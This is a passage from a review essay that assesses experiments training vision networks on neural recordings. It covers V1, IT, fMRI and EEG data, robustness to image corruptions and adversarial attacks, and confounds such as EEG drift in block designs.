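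Safarani and colleagues report that the monkey network came close to the Oracle on many corruptions, so better V1 data could add little there unless the later layers changed too. But the Oracle was trained on the same 14 corruptions used in the test, so it gives no upper limit on performance for distortions that nobody anticipated, where monkey data would be most useful.

### Why the shuffled controls disagree

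The studies seem to contradict each other about whether the content of the brain responses matters. Comparing their numbers shows where they differ.

| Experiment and measure | No brain data | Shuffled | Real or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirlot and colleagues, clean accuracy | 47.4% | about 52% | 52.3% |
| Federer and colleagues, errors in the right category | 22.8% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Safarani and colleagues, clean accuracy | 49.3% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
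| Safarani and colleagues, robustness score | 100% | 98% | 118% |
| Li and colleagues, smallest harmful pixel change | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |

Shuffled data works about as well as real data only on clean images, and only in CORnet-Z. A small network that overfits its training images can benefit from almost any extra constraint, and the large effect of changing the training algorithm suggests that CORnet-Z still had easy improvements left. Safarani and colleagues had already cropped, flipped and rotated their training images and penalized large weights, so an arbitrary constraint had less room to help. Pirlot and colleagues flipped and rotated images for ResNet-50, and the gain from brain data nearly vanished. On this reading, the accuracy gains came mostly from ordinary regularization, and we can learn little about brains from them.

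Networks trained with real responses were more robust than those trained with shuffled ones in every comparison. Results differ on whether shuffled responses help at all, partly because of how robustness is scored. In Safarani and colleagues' experiment, the network trained with shuffled responses was, in relative terms, 9 percent less accurate than the baseline on clean images but only 2 percent less accurate on corrupted ones. The fraction of its clean accuracy that it kept on corrupted images was therefore about 8 percent higher than the baseline's. For the network trained with monkey responses, that fraction was about 26 percent higher. By this measure, shuffled data helped a little and real data helped more, as in the mouse experiment.

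Differences in the recordings are another possible explanation. Federer and colleagues used anaesthetized animals' responses to 270 images, and they expect larger gains from recordings in awake animals. If the recordings they used contained very little information about the images, shuffling them would have removed little. Pirlot and colleagues found that shuffling the same recordings affected adversarial robustness, so the recordings must have contained some information, but that finding depends on the single-step attack.

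### A preference for low spatial frequencies

If the content of V1 responses does make networks more robust, the next question is which part of it does so. In the 2023 paper, Zhe Li and several other members of the mouse team proposed a modest answer, that the responses lead networks to rely more on low spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls across a given distance. Broad patches of light and shade have low frequencies, and fine texture and pixel noise have high ones. A network that relies mainly on low frequencies will be harder to disturb. Averaging over blocks of three by three pixels, for instance, cuts independent noise to a third but barely changes a broad patch of sky. Natural images also vary most at low frequencies, so an attacker limited to those frequencies needs larger changes to push an image across a class boundary.

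Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues first repeated the robustness tests on the mouse and monkey networks with more corruptions and stronger attacks, and both kinds of brain data still helped. The average image change needed to force a chosen wrong answer rose from 1.34 to 3.09 grey levels with mouse data and from 1.93 to 2.64 with monkey data. These figures are higher than those of 2019 partly because forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer. On corrupted images, both networks improved most when the noise had high spatial frequencies.

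They then built hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, such as the broad shapes of a ship and the fine detail of a frog. They varied the cut-off between the two to find where a network chose each label equally often. A lower cut-off means that the network needs less low-frequency content to choose the label of the low-frequency image. Training with mouse data lowered this cut-off from 0.528 to 0.371 of the highest frequency the image can hold. Monkey data lowered it from 0.426 to 0.376, less than a third as much.

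Analysis of the attacks gave a similar result. Half of the power in the smallest successful perturbations lay below 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network and 0.316 for the mouse-regularized one. For the monkey network, the shift was only from 0.316 to 0.306, well within the variation between images.

The difference between mice and monkeys fits what physiologists know about their eyesight. V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 light-dark cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in monkeys, based on their preferred spatial frequency and the size at which the animals saw the pictures. One cycle for a typical mouse neuron therefore covers more than a third of the picture.

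If low frequencies explain the robustness, blurring the images should work without any brain data. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of ResNet18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10. It became about as robust as several networks designed for robustness, while its accuracy on clean images stayed near 90 percent. Too much blur made the results worse. On the larger images of ImageNet, blur explained less of other networks' robustness.

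A shift towards low frequencies is a strong but incomplete alternative explanation for the mouse result. The researchers showed that training on mouse data causes this shift, and that such a shift can make networks robust. But the mouse network worked on grey images and they left it out of the comparison with blur, so they did not show how much of its gain in robustness a matched blur would reproduce.

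The monkey result is harder to explain by frequency filtering alone. Safarani and colleagues tested that explanation in 2021 by reconstructing noisy photographs from the activity of the co-trained layer. They limited the total contrast of each reconstruction so that the contrast would go to the features the layer is most sensitive to. The monkey network favoured edges and object boundaries. As a control, they gave the original noisy image the same mix of frequencies as the reconstruction. It still had more background noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction, so filtering by frequency could not have produced the whole effect. In 70 other photographs, the monkey network also put more contrast than the Oracle or the ordinary network into regions that tend to attract people's gaze. They stress that this is a correlation, and that nobody had shown that emphasising these regions causes the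 robustness.

The pattern of gains across corruptions still supports the frequency account for the monkey data. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues class all four weather corruptions (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) as low-frequency. Training on monkey data gave no gain against them, as one would expect if the network had mainly learned to rely less on fine detail. A preference for low frequencies probably explains much of the mouse result and some of the monkey result.

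### Building V1 in by hand

Neuroscientists have measured the responses of V1 neurons for decades, and that knowledge can also be built directly into a network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) observed that classifiers whose layers better matched macaque V1 were also harder to attack, so they built VOneNet, an ordinary classifier with a simulated V1 as its first stage.

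The simulated stage passes the image through Gabor filters, each of which responds to a patch of stripes of a certain width and angle. Half of its 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when the light and dark stripes fall in the right places, and half imitate complex cells, which still respond when the stripes shift. A last step adds random variation like that of real neurons. Training changes only the layers after this stage and uses no recordings. The filters are based on published statistics on the stripe widths, angles and sizes to which V1 neurons respond most strongly.

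Dapello and colleagues tested VOneNets on full ImageNet, a much harder task than those in the four recording experiments. On a benchmark combining corruptions with attacks by someone who knows the network's weights, VOneNets outperformed their ordinary counterparts by 18 percent and the best existing defences by 3 percent. All parts of the stage contributed to the improvement.

The random variation makes the adversarial part of this result less certain. Gradient-based attacks can fail against a network whose outputs vary randomly, simply because each computed gradient is unreliable. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues note that defences based on randomness have often failed once attackers averaged over many random draws, and they left stochastic networks out of their study for this reason. Dapello and colleagues did add further controls for these attacks to a revised version of their paper.

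Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, removed the random variation and tested whether the exact mix of filters matters by comparing two VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet. One drew its filters from the distributions measured in macaques, and the other drew them evenly from the same range. On corrupted images, the macaque version was a relative 7.85 percent more accurate than an ordinary ResNet18, and it improved in every category of corruption. The even version was 8.72 percent worse than the macaque version, or about level with the ordinary network. The improvement therefore depended on having the V1-like filters in the proportions found in macaques.

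They considered the objection that the macaque mix merely blurs the image, but rejected it because both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the macaque version did slightly better on clean images. Their own measurements weaken this argument, because in the macaque version, filters for higher frequencies responded less strongly, and the filters with the most influence on later layers were tuned to somewhat lower frequencies than in the even version. So the network could rely less on fine detail even though it has a similar number of filters for it.

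Networks trained without any V1 model or data also show a link between robustness and the frequencies V1 prefers. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* tested robust and non-robust networks with striped patches, as a physiologist would, and found that the robust networks' preferred frequencies were closer to those of macaque V1. But discarding fine detail does not fully explain robustness. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the high-frequency filters from VOneNet made it more robust to blur but less robust to attacks.

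VOneNet is a serious alternative to training on V1 recordings because it needs no new animal experiments and researchers can change one component at a time to see what it does. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends it by simulating the visual processing before the cortex. Safarani and colleagues defend co-training by arguing that it works with existing architectures and carries over easily to higher brain areas. This argument is weak for V1, where good hand-built models exist, but much stronger for areas such as IT, whose neurons nobody can yet describe with a short list of filters.

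## Training experiments with recordings from inferior temporal cortex

Researchers have no good hand-built model of IT, so they rely mainly on recordings to bring its properties into a network. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) tried this with a network that already recognized objects well in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They wanted to know whether a closer match to IT would make the network harder to attack and its mistakes more like people's.

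### Three macaques for training, three for testing

The team recorded from electrode arrays implanted in the inferior temporal cortex of six rhesus macaques while the animals passively viewed images. They used data from three animals for training and held back data from the other three for testing. The training images showed objects from a small number of categories.

The network was CORnet-S, a larger network in the same family as CORnet-Z. It has the same four stages but is recurrent, meaning that a stage can process its own output again before passing it on. Dapello and colleagues started from a version trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its weights on the sum of a classification loss and a CKA loss, which compared its IT stage with the recordings. They used six weightings of the two losses and five random seeds for each, which gave 30 networks with varying similarity to IT.

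Training on CKA can raise CKA without making a network more brain-like in other ways, so the tests on new data matter more than the training score. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where James DiCarlo led the research, reports that the fine-tuned network also matched IT better in a monkey whose data was not used in training, even on new images. The network had therefore learned something that different monkeys share, not just the quirks of particular electrodes.

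### Scoring errors image by image

Two observers can be equally accurate overall but do poorly on different images. Suppose people recognize the bear in four photographs on 95, 90, 60 and 55 percent of trials. Network A scores 90, 85, 65 and 60 percent, and network B scores 60, 65, 85 and 90 percent. All three average 75 percent, but across the four images, A's scores correlate with the human scores at almost 1 and B's at almost −1.

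Real comparisons use hundreds of images of several objects. Researchers often subtract each object's average score first, because otherwise a network could get a high correlation just by finding bears easier than chairs, as people do. They also correct for noise, since a limited number of trials gives only a rough estimate of how hard an image is. The usual correction is

corrected consistency = r / √(reliability of human scores × reliability of network scores)

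where r is the raw correlation and each reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. With a raw correlation of 0.4, a human reliability of 0.64 and a perfectly repeatable network, the corrected value is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A value of 1 is the ceiling, at which the network predicts the human pattern as well as the data allow.

Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, compares individual answers instead of averages. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. In the earlier example, a person and a network were each right on 90 percent of images. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of images. If they matched this way on 91 percent instead, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

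In experiments with over a million trials by people and macaques, standard networks predicted which objects primates confuse but did much worse at predicting which individual images primates get wrong. Dapello and colleagues found that networks more similar to IT also matched people's image-by-image errors more closely. The match was still incomplete, and they call for larger neural datasets to improve it.

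There is independent evidence that IT activity contains this pattern of errors. Djambazovska's master's thesis, *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (2023), tested people, monkeys and networks on objects in normal, misleading, blurred and missing surroundings. Most networks captured which kinds of surroundings made recognition hard, but not which images. A simple classifier that read the object from 192 IT sites in one monkey predicted the image-level pattern better than any of the networks did. Djambazovska then fitted a curve to estimate the effect of adding more sites, which gave a corrected consistency of 1.05, effectively the ceiling, at 388 sites. Because this extrapolates to about twice the number of recorded sites, the exact figure is not very reliable, but it suggests that IT activity contains more information about human-like errors than networks have so far learned.

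### An attack of a quarter of a grey level

Dapello and colleagues ran their adversarial tests with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows all the network's weights. It repeats a smaller version of the single-step attack that Pirlot and colleagues used, and cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit. Its many small steps usually find smaller harmful changes than a single step would.

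However, no pixel could change by more than 1/1020 of the range from black to white, which is a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round such a change away, so an attacker would have to feed the altered values directly into the network.

A change this small can still matter because a large image has so many pixels. CORnet-S takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit gives each number a weight of plus or minus 0.1, as in the earlier one-unit example. Moving every number up or down by 1/1020 at random typically changes the unit's sum by about 0.04, while moving each one in the direction that matches the sign of its weight raises the sum by 14.8.

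The networks that were more similar to IT identified more images correctly under this attack. This is evidence that the training changed the network's sensitivity, but it is far from a practical defence. The adversarially trained network in the mouse experiment of Li and colleagues withstood changes about 30 times as large, though on much smaller images. DiCarlo acknowledges that stronger attacks still fool the IT-trained model, and says they fool people too. IT itself may be an imperfect model for robustness, since *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports measurements of how sensitive macaque IT neurons are to images altered in this way.

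Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants resistance to attacks, but it seems less reliable for producing human-like errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies using Cohen's kappa in which robust networks still differed from people in their error patterns. The IT result is interesting because resistance to attacks and similarity to human errors improved together, even though the training included neither attacked images nor human answers.

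### What the correlation across 30 networks adds

Dapello and colleagues also checked whether the benefits grew with similarity to IT, which a single comparison between a treated and an untreated network cannot show. Similarity to IT correlated strongly with human-like behaviour, and robustness rose with it as well. They measured similarity on held-out animals, so a network could not score well by memorizing the training recordings.

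The correlation between similarity to IT and robustness is only limited evidence that one causes the other. The researchers varied the weight of the brain loss, and a larger weight may separately raise the similarity to IT and restrain the network in a general way that makes it harder to attack. Similarity and robustness would then rise together even though neither caused the other. The 30 networks also share one architecture and one pretrained starting point. Five networks were trained at each of six weights, and those with the same weight differ only by chance, so in this respect the experiment has closer to six independent data points than 30.

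Control targets can separate these explanations. Dapello and colleagues replaced the IT responses with random Gaussian numbers and, separately, with IT responses shuffled across images. If giving more weight to a loss based on such targets increases robustness but not similarity to IT, the restraint must be responsible. Neither control tests whether any good representation of the objects would work as well as a monkey's. Testing that would require using another network as the teacher, as in Li and colleagues' control with VGG-19, or comparing against a network trained on the same images with only their category labels. The second comparison is especially relevant to IT because images of the same kind of object tend to produce similar activity there, so matching that activity gives the network much of the information in the labels.

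Making a network more robust may also make it more similar to IT. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers exaggerated the image features that a network predicted would drive particular IT neurons, then showed the resulting images to the same monkey the next day. The neurons' firing followed the intended levels precisely when the network had been adversarially trained, but control was much weaker with an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had not been trained on IT data, so robustness training by itself seems to produce features that matter to IT neurons. This makes a real link between robustness and similarity to IT more plausible, but it also means that a correlation between them cannot show that similarity caused the robustness.

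### Few sites and few categories

A network fine-tuned on these recordings might learn the statistics of the images used and little about vision in general. Electrode arrays in a few animals sample only a tiny part of IT, and images from a few categories cover only a small part of what monkeys and people see.

Dapello and colleagues tested the network on new images of the same type and on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The gains in robustness and human-like behaviour carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories outside the IT training set. So the network had learned more than the look of the training images, but what it had learned was specific to those kinds of object. A general improvement in its visual processing should have helped with other objects too. This is the study's most serious limit for anyone hoping to make a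 network with 1,000 classes more reliable.

Djambazovska tested whether much more varied data would help. She used recordings from more than 4,300 reliable IT sites in five macaques that together had viewed about 700,000 images similar to those in ImageNet. She trained AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier, on 50,000 images from each of three animals and kept the other two animals for testing. One version learned only to predict the neural responses, and another alternated between that task and ImageNet classification. A control network got additional ImageNet training without neural data.

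The IT-trained networks predicted responses in the new animals better, and Djambazovska reports that they were also more robust to image distortions and attacks. Her control rules out extra classification practice as the explanation, but not the general effect of adding a second training target. The attack also used steps half as large as the maximum change allowed, so its coarse search could miss smaller harmful changes. Her results are therefore stronger evidence that IT training carries over to new animals than of any particular gain in adversarial robustness.

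### What IT might add to V1

Training on IT data should have different benefits from training on V1 data. IT responses depend less on an object's position and size than V1 responses do, so matching IT pushes a network to represent different views of an object alike and to keep different objects apart. The brain loss for IT is also applied near the end of the network, so it affects almost every layer and leaves few later layers that could undo its effect. In Safarani and colleagues' V1 experiment, by contrast, the later layers limited how robust the network could become.

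*Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System* (Dapello, 2022), a dissertation that covers both approaches, reports that random variation in the simulated V1 responses was critical to VOneNet's robustness. The IT method instead changes the network's learned weights, so the two might complement each other. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes combining several brain-like stages as a key next step.

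In 2026, Jain and colleagues trained the much smaller CORnet-Z using recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. With deep CCA, training on V1 alone or V4 alone did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the 19 kinds of corruption, but training on IT alone improved it on two, pixelation and JPEG compression. When they trained on all three areas with VICReg, accuracy improved on four others: fog, frost, changed contrast and changed colour saturation.

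Safarani and colleagues' V1 training gave no benefit on weather effects, so the gains that Jain and colleagues found on fog and frost may come from something that V4 and IT supply and V1 does not. Shuffling the brain data made a significant difference for 9 of the 19 corruptions, including fog, frost and contrast, so the content of the recordings mattered. But Jain and colleagues used VICReg only with all three areas together and tested single areas with a different loss, so these results don't show how much of the gain on fog came from IT.

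Jain and colleagues were surprised that deep CCA did so little, given the success of Dapello and colleagues, and suggest three reasons for the difference. The earlier team used CKA, trained a deeper network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and used a narrow set of images that may have evoked more consistent responses. The first two reasons seem more likely, since both teams appear to have drawn on the same public collection of images for at least part of their IT data. Jain and colleagues also measured accuracy on corrupted images, whereas Dapello and colleagues measured it under adversarial attack.

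### Passive viewing and active tasks

In most of these recordings, the animals had no task except to look. Outside the laboratory, animals look at things for a purpose, and IT activity may change with that purpose. Training on passive recordings could therefore leave out part of what makes primate recognition work.

In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) at York University in Canada recorded from 155 and 109 reliable IT sites in two macaques. The team included Kohitij Kar, who shared first authorship of the 2023 study with Dapello. The macaques saw the same 1,320 images twice, once passively and once while choosing which object was present. The team tested how well 38 networks predicted the responses.

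The networks did modestly but significantly worse on the recordings from the active task, although the team had expected them to do better because they had learned to recognize objects. The drop was much larger for activity 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for activity at 70 to 100 milliseconds. The first wave of activity runs mostly forward through the visual areas, while later activity also reflects feedback and recurrent processing, which current networks capture poorly. The team also predicted network activity from IT and described the same overall drop, but the difference was not significant in their own statistics (p = 0.577).

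Responses from the active task were also better at predicting which images the monkeys would get right. When the researchers learned a mapping from passive to active responses and applied it to the networks' activations, the networks predicted behaviour better too. Passive data may therefore lack some of the information that would make a network's errors more human-like. The choice of time window could make this worse. Djambazovska, for example, averaged activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds, which ends just as the York team's late phase begins.

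Fide and colleagues still defend large passive datasets, because the differences were modest and such data capture the forward part of IT processing. The training results fit that view, since training on passive recordings was enough to bring CORnet-S's errors closer to people's. The York study used two animals and included no training experiment, so it cannot show how much better active recordings would work for training. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same network, one on the passive and one on the active responses of the same neurons to the same images, and compare their errors with people's.

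## Training vision networks on human fMRI and EEG

Because fMRI and EEG require no surgery, researchers can also train networks on the brain activity of people, whose judgments the networks are supposed to match. But both methods provide a much coarser signal than the animal recordings do.

### Weighting photographs by the brain's response

*Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2018) used fMRI data to change how much each training photograph counted, without changing how the images were represented. The data came from one person who had looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. The study used 1,427 voxels from seven high-level visual regions to help train classifiers to detect people, animals, buildings or food in photographs.

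For each category, they first trained a classifier on the voxels alone. For a given photograph, it produced a probability c that the brain activity came from, say, an animal picture. Photographs with a high c tended to show a single, dominant animal. A second classifier then learned to recognize animals from the images. It was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Its usual penalty for a photograph is max(0, 1 − z), where z is positive if the answer is right and above 1 if it is right by a comfortable margin. Fong and colleagues multiplied this penalty by a weight from the brain data:

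loss = (1 + c) × max(0, 1 − z)

Suppose the classifier gets z = 0.2 on two animal photographs, so that each would normally have a loss of 0.8. If c is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the losses become 1.52 and 0.88, and training gives more weight to the first. Once trained, the classifier needs no brain data.

The weights improved accuracy significantly in all four categories (p < 0.01). The gain was larger when the classifier used a simple hand-designed summary of edge directions than when it used AlexNet's outputs. Fong and colleagues suggest that this is because AlexNet's features already contained some of the information in the brain data. Weights from a brain area that responds to bodies helped most with people and animals, and weights from an area that responds to places helped with buildings.

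This result could have a simpler explanation than a specific contribution from the brain. The value c estimates whether a photograph belongs to the category, so it is mostly high for animal photographs and low for the rest, and the weights partly repeat the labels. They penalize mistakes on animals up to twice as heavily. They also make the classifier fit its training examples more closely, and the researchers had fixed the setting that controls this without tuning it. A region that distinguishes the category well produces weights that follow the labels more closely, which could explain the differences between regions. A better control would shuffle the weights among the animal photographs and, separately, among the others. If the gain remained, it could not come from the brain's response to particular pictures.

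### Seven regions as teachers

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues changed the network's representation and tested whether later visual regions provide better training signals than earlier ones. They retitled the paper *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* when they revised it in 2025. Their recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI. The main results rest on one participant, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

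The team used seven regions: V1, V2, V4, the ventral-occipital area (VO), the posterior parahippocampal cortex (PHC), the lateral-occipital area (LO) and the temporal-occipital area (TO). For each region, they fitted an encoding model using 8,859 photographs and then froze it. Its predictions could be used in place of scans for pictures the participant had never seen. They then trained a ResNet18 jointly to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet categories and to match the predicted brain responses through a linear readout from its last shared layer.

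There were four control networks. One was trained without brain data, and another was trained to match the outputs of an untrained encoding model with random weights. The other two were trained to match V1 or TO responses predicted for the wrong photographs.

The main test was projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Dapello and colleagues used, at strengths of one to seven grey levels per pixel, or 4 to 28 times the limit in the macaque IT experiment. The four controls were about equally vulnerable, and all seven brain-guided networks were more robust. The networks guided by V1 and V2 gained the least robustness, followed by V4, then LO, VO and PHC, and the network guided by TO gained the most. The order was similar for three other participants.

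The order also held under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, which combines several methods so that a network is less likely to look robust only because one method failed. Gains were smaller on the tiny images of CIFAR-100. The order held again when the researchers froze the networks and used their features to write image captions.

In slides for a 2024 talk, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, the team gave the largest gain as a "22% accuracy increase". This may not mean 22 percentage points, because the paper divides each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. A network can score higher on this ratio while getting fewer attacked images right. For example, a network that falls from 60 to 36 percent scores 0.6, while one that falls from 80 to 40 percent scores 0.5. A follow-up paper by Shao, Ren and colleagues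 (2026), *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, scored the same kinds of network by accuracy under attack alone, with five training runs each. Robustness still rose towards the later regions, so a loss of clean accuracy does not explain the pattern.

### Why TO may be the best teacher

Robustness rose with the region's stage in the visual system, but it is less clear that the stage caused the rise. TO also had the cleanest signal, with a higher noise ceiling and a more accurate encoding model than the other regions, and Shao, Ma and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of signal quality from the effect of what TO represents. TO is also not an obvious endpoint for a hierarchy of object recognition. It is sensitive to motion and overlaps an area that other researchers study mainly for its motion sensitivity, though they have also linked that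 area to three-dimensional shape.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the later regions. All seven readouts were attached to the end of the network, where activity has to identify the object but doesn't have to encode exactly where its edges are. V1 responses depend heavily on where edges are, so they are a poor target for that layer, as Federer and colleagues had already found. A fairer comparison would attach each region's readout to the layer that best predicts that region.

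The controls show that the target must contain information about the photograph. But the shuffled controls are weak tests of whether ordinary regularization could explain the results, because a readout can fit a shuffled target about as well as possible without using the image. As in the macaque IT study, no control used another trained network as the teacher, so category information alone might explain some of the later regions' advantage.

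The team compared brain guidance with weight decay, a standard regularizer that penalizes large weights. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen so that the loss changed about as smoothly with the image as in the brain-guided networks. All the networks classified composite pictures, such as the shape of a llama filled with the texture of broccoli. People almost always classify such pictures by shape, but the untreated network mostly went by texture. Guidance from later regions shifted choices towards shape more than weight decay did. At equal smoothness, the brain-guided networks were also harder to fool with attack images made for the untreated network, so a smoother loss doesn't fully explain their robustness.

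### A correlation of 0.98 that was not a cause

In the mouse experiments, much of the gain seemed to come from a preference for low spatial frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether the same was true of the human data. They also considered a band of medium frequencies, 28 to 56 light-dark cycles per image, which earlier researchers had found to be critical for human object recognition and had named the "human channel".

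They first attacked the seven brain-guided networks and the controls, then measured which frequencies the successful attacks used. An attacker with a limited budget concentrates on the frequencies a network is most sensitive to. Across the ten networks compared with the untreated baseline, the share of attack power in the human channel had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The share below 3.5 cycles per image had a correlation of 0.87. Both results seem to support a frequency explanation.

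The researchers then trained new networks without brain data to rely on these frequencies. They replaced 30 or 50 percent of the training photographs with versions that kept only the chosen band intact. In the other bands, the light and dark stripes kept their contrast but moved to random positions, which destroyed the shapes they formed. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band.

Training networks towards the human channel made them less robust than the baseline, and the higher dose reduced robustness further. Training towards both bands together also reduced robustness. Training towards low frequencies alone improved robustness slightly at best, although it shifted the networks' frequency preferences much further than brain guidance had. If low frequencies were the main reason the brain-guided networks were robust, the networks trained towards low frequencies alone should have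 been at least as robust.

This doesn't refute the frequency account of the mouse results. Mouse V1 prefers much lower frequencies than human vision does, and Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues imposed a low-frequency preference by placing a fixed blur in front of the network rather than by altering the training images. Shao, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a built-in constraint might work where training examples do not, but point out that a blur layer changes the gradients an attacker relies on. For the human fMRI data, frequency preference appears to be a by-product, based on their experiment. A nearly perfect correlation of this kind can disappear when researchers manipulate the supposed cause directly, which is another reason for caution about the correlation across the 30 networks in the macaque IT study.

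The same study compared gains in robustness with similarity to the brain. It measured how far apart the representations of 1,000 photographs were in each network and in the participant's V1, V4 and TO. The networks guided by each region served as the reference for how similar a network could be to that region. Only one frequency-trained network was closer to V1 or V4 than the baseline, and it improved much less than the brain-guided networks did. Every network, including the baseline, was more similar to TO than to V1 or V4, perhaps because TO and image classifiers both group pictures by category. A high similarity score is not enough for robustness, since the baseline had a fairly high score for TO but was still easy to attack.

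Shao, Ren and colleagues favour the explanation that the gains come from how the networks arrange categories. In the brain-guided networks, pictures of the same kind of object formed tighter groups that were easier to separate with a flat boundary. They report that in their earlier work, giving a network only the coarse arrangement of human representations reproduced the pattern of gains. If they are right, a network may need very little of the detail in a brain scan, and a cheaper source of the same arrangement might work as well.

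### The EEG classifier that learned the time

EEG is cheaper and more portable than fMRI. In *Deep learning human mind for automated visual classification*, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) reported that a network could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. They then trained an image network to produce the EEG network's internal code for each picture and classified pictures from that code. They described this as the first computer vision method driven by brain signals.

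Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, traced the result to the order of the pictures. Each of the six participants saw 50 photographs of one class in a row, for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then 50 photographs of the next class. EEG signals drift slowly, for instance as the electrical properties of the skin change, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is looking at.

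If the voltage at one electrode rose gradually by 4 microvolts during each block, and the third block showed pianos, every piano recording would fall between 8 and 12 microvolts. The researchers divided the photographs at random into training and test sets, so the test recordings came from the same blocks as the training recordings. A classifier that had learned "8 to 12 microvolts means piano" would therefore get the test pianos right too. It would have learned when each recording took place, so it would do just as well if the person had kept their eyes shut.

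Li, Johansen and colleagues supported this account with several tests:

- A single millisecond of EEG, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, still gave accuracy above 90 percent with the original network. The response to a picture unfolds over time, so one instant should reveal much less.
- Filtering out the slow components reduced accuracy from about 93 to about 32 percent.
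- When all test recordings came from blocks that were absent from training, accuracy fell to chance.
- In new recordings from one person who saw the classes in mixed order, accuracy was at chance. When the researchers relabelled those pictures by the block in which they appeared, accuracy rose far above chance, although each block now contained many kinds of object.

The test with held-out blocks is less decisive than it seems because each person saw only one block per class. The training examples for a held-out block therefore had to come from other people, whose EEG differs. The relabelling test avoids this problem and shows directly that a classifier can recognize a stretch of time from EEG when there is no common object to recognize.

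In the most damaging test for training vision networks, the critics replaced the image classifier's EEG codes with random numbers, and the classifier did as well or better. An arbitrary code that differs between classes is just another way to write the class label, so an image network can learn it without brain data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) still cites the 2017 study among the evidence that brain recordings can improve deep learning, but the study can't count as evidence for that after this control.

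### The reply and the later designs

Several of the original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They concede that slow activity had inflated the 83 percent accuracy. With proper filtering, they report about 50 percent on the same recordings, still 20 times chance, and they argue that drift contributed little to the remaining accuracy. They reason that if drift identified the block, their classifiers should also have been able to identify it from activity recorded during the blank screens between blocks, but accuracy there was only slightly above chance.

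Palazzo and colleagues also blame the critics' recordings. The original sessions lasted about four minutes with rests in between, while the critics recorded for over 23 minutes and reported no breaks, so the participant may have stopped paying attention and the signal may have been mostly drift. In Palazzo and colleagues' own mixed-order experiment, which lasted about 11.5 minutes, labelling pictures by block raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, compared with about 50 in the critics' data.

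The reply makes it plausible that drift was worse in the critics' data, but it does not show that the original claim was right. In the team's mixed-order recordings, classifiers trained on the correct object labels also performed at chance. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to the weaker signal that mixed designs produce. They may be right, but no one in this dispute has decoded object class from a recording in which it did not coincide with time. The 50 percent figure still comes from blocks that contributed to both training and test sets. Filtering removes slow drift, but not faster signals that can also differ between blocks, such as muscle tension. Both teams' mixed-order experiments were small, and Palazzo and colleagues say that the question needs further study.

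The group's follow-up papers, which trained networks on images and EEG together, do not settle the matter because they also used the block design. A sounder experiment mixes the classes and takes its test data from separate stretches of recording. Lu, Wang and Golomb trained their ReAlnet models on EEG from people who saw many kinds of object in rapid, mixed order. These image classifiers learned to reproduce the EEG that each photograph evoked while still naming the object. The main reported gain is greater similarity to human brain activity, in fMRI as well as EEG. This is good evidence that EEG can shape a network's representation, but a network that is more similar to a brain does not necessarily recognize objects better.

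### Scans of people and recordings of animals

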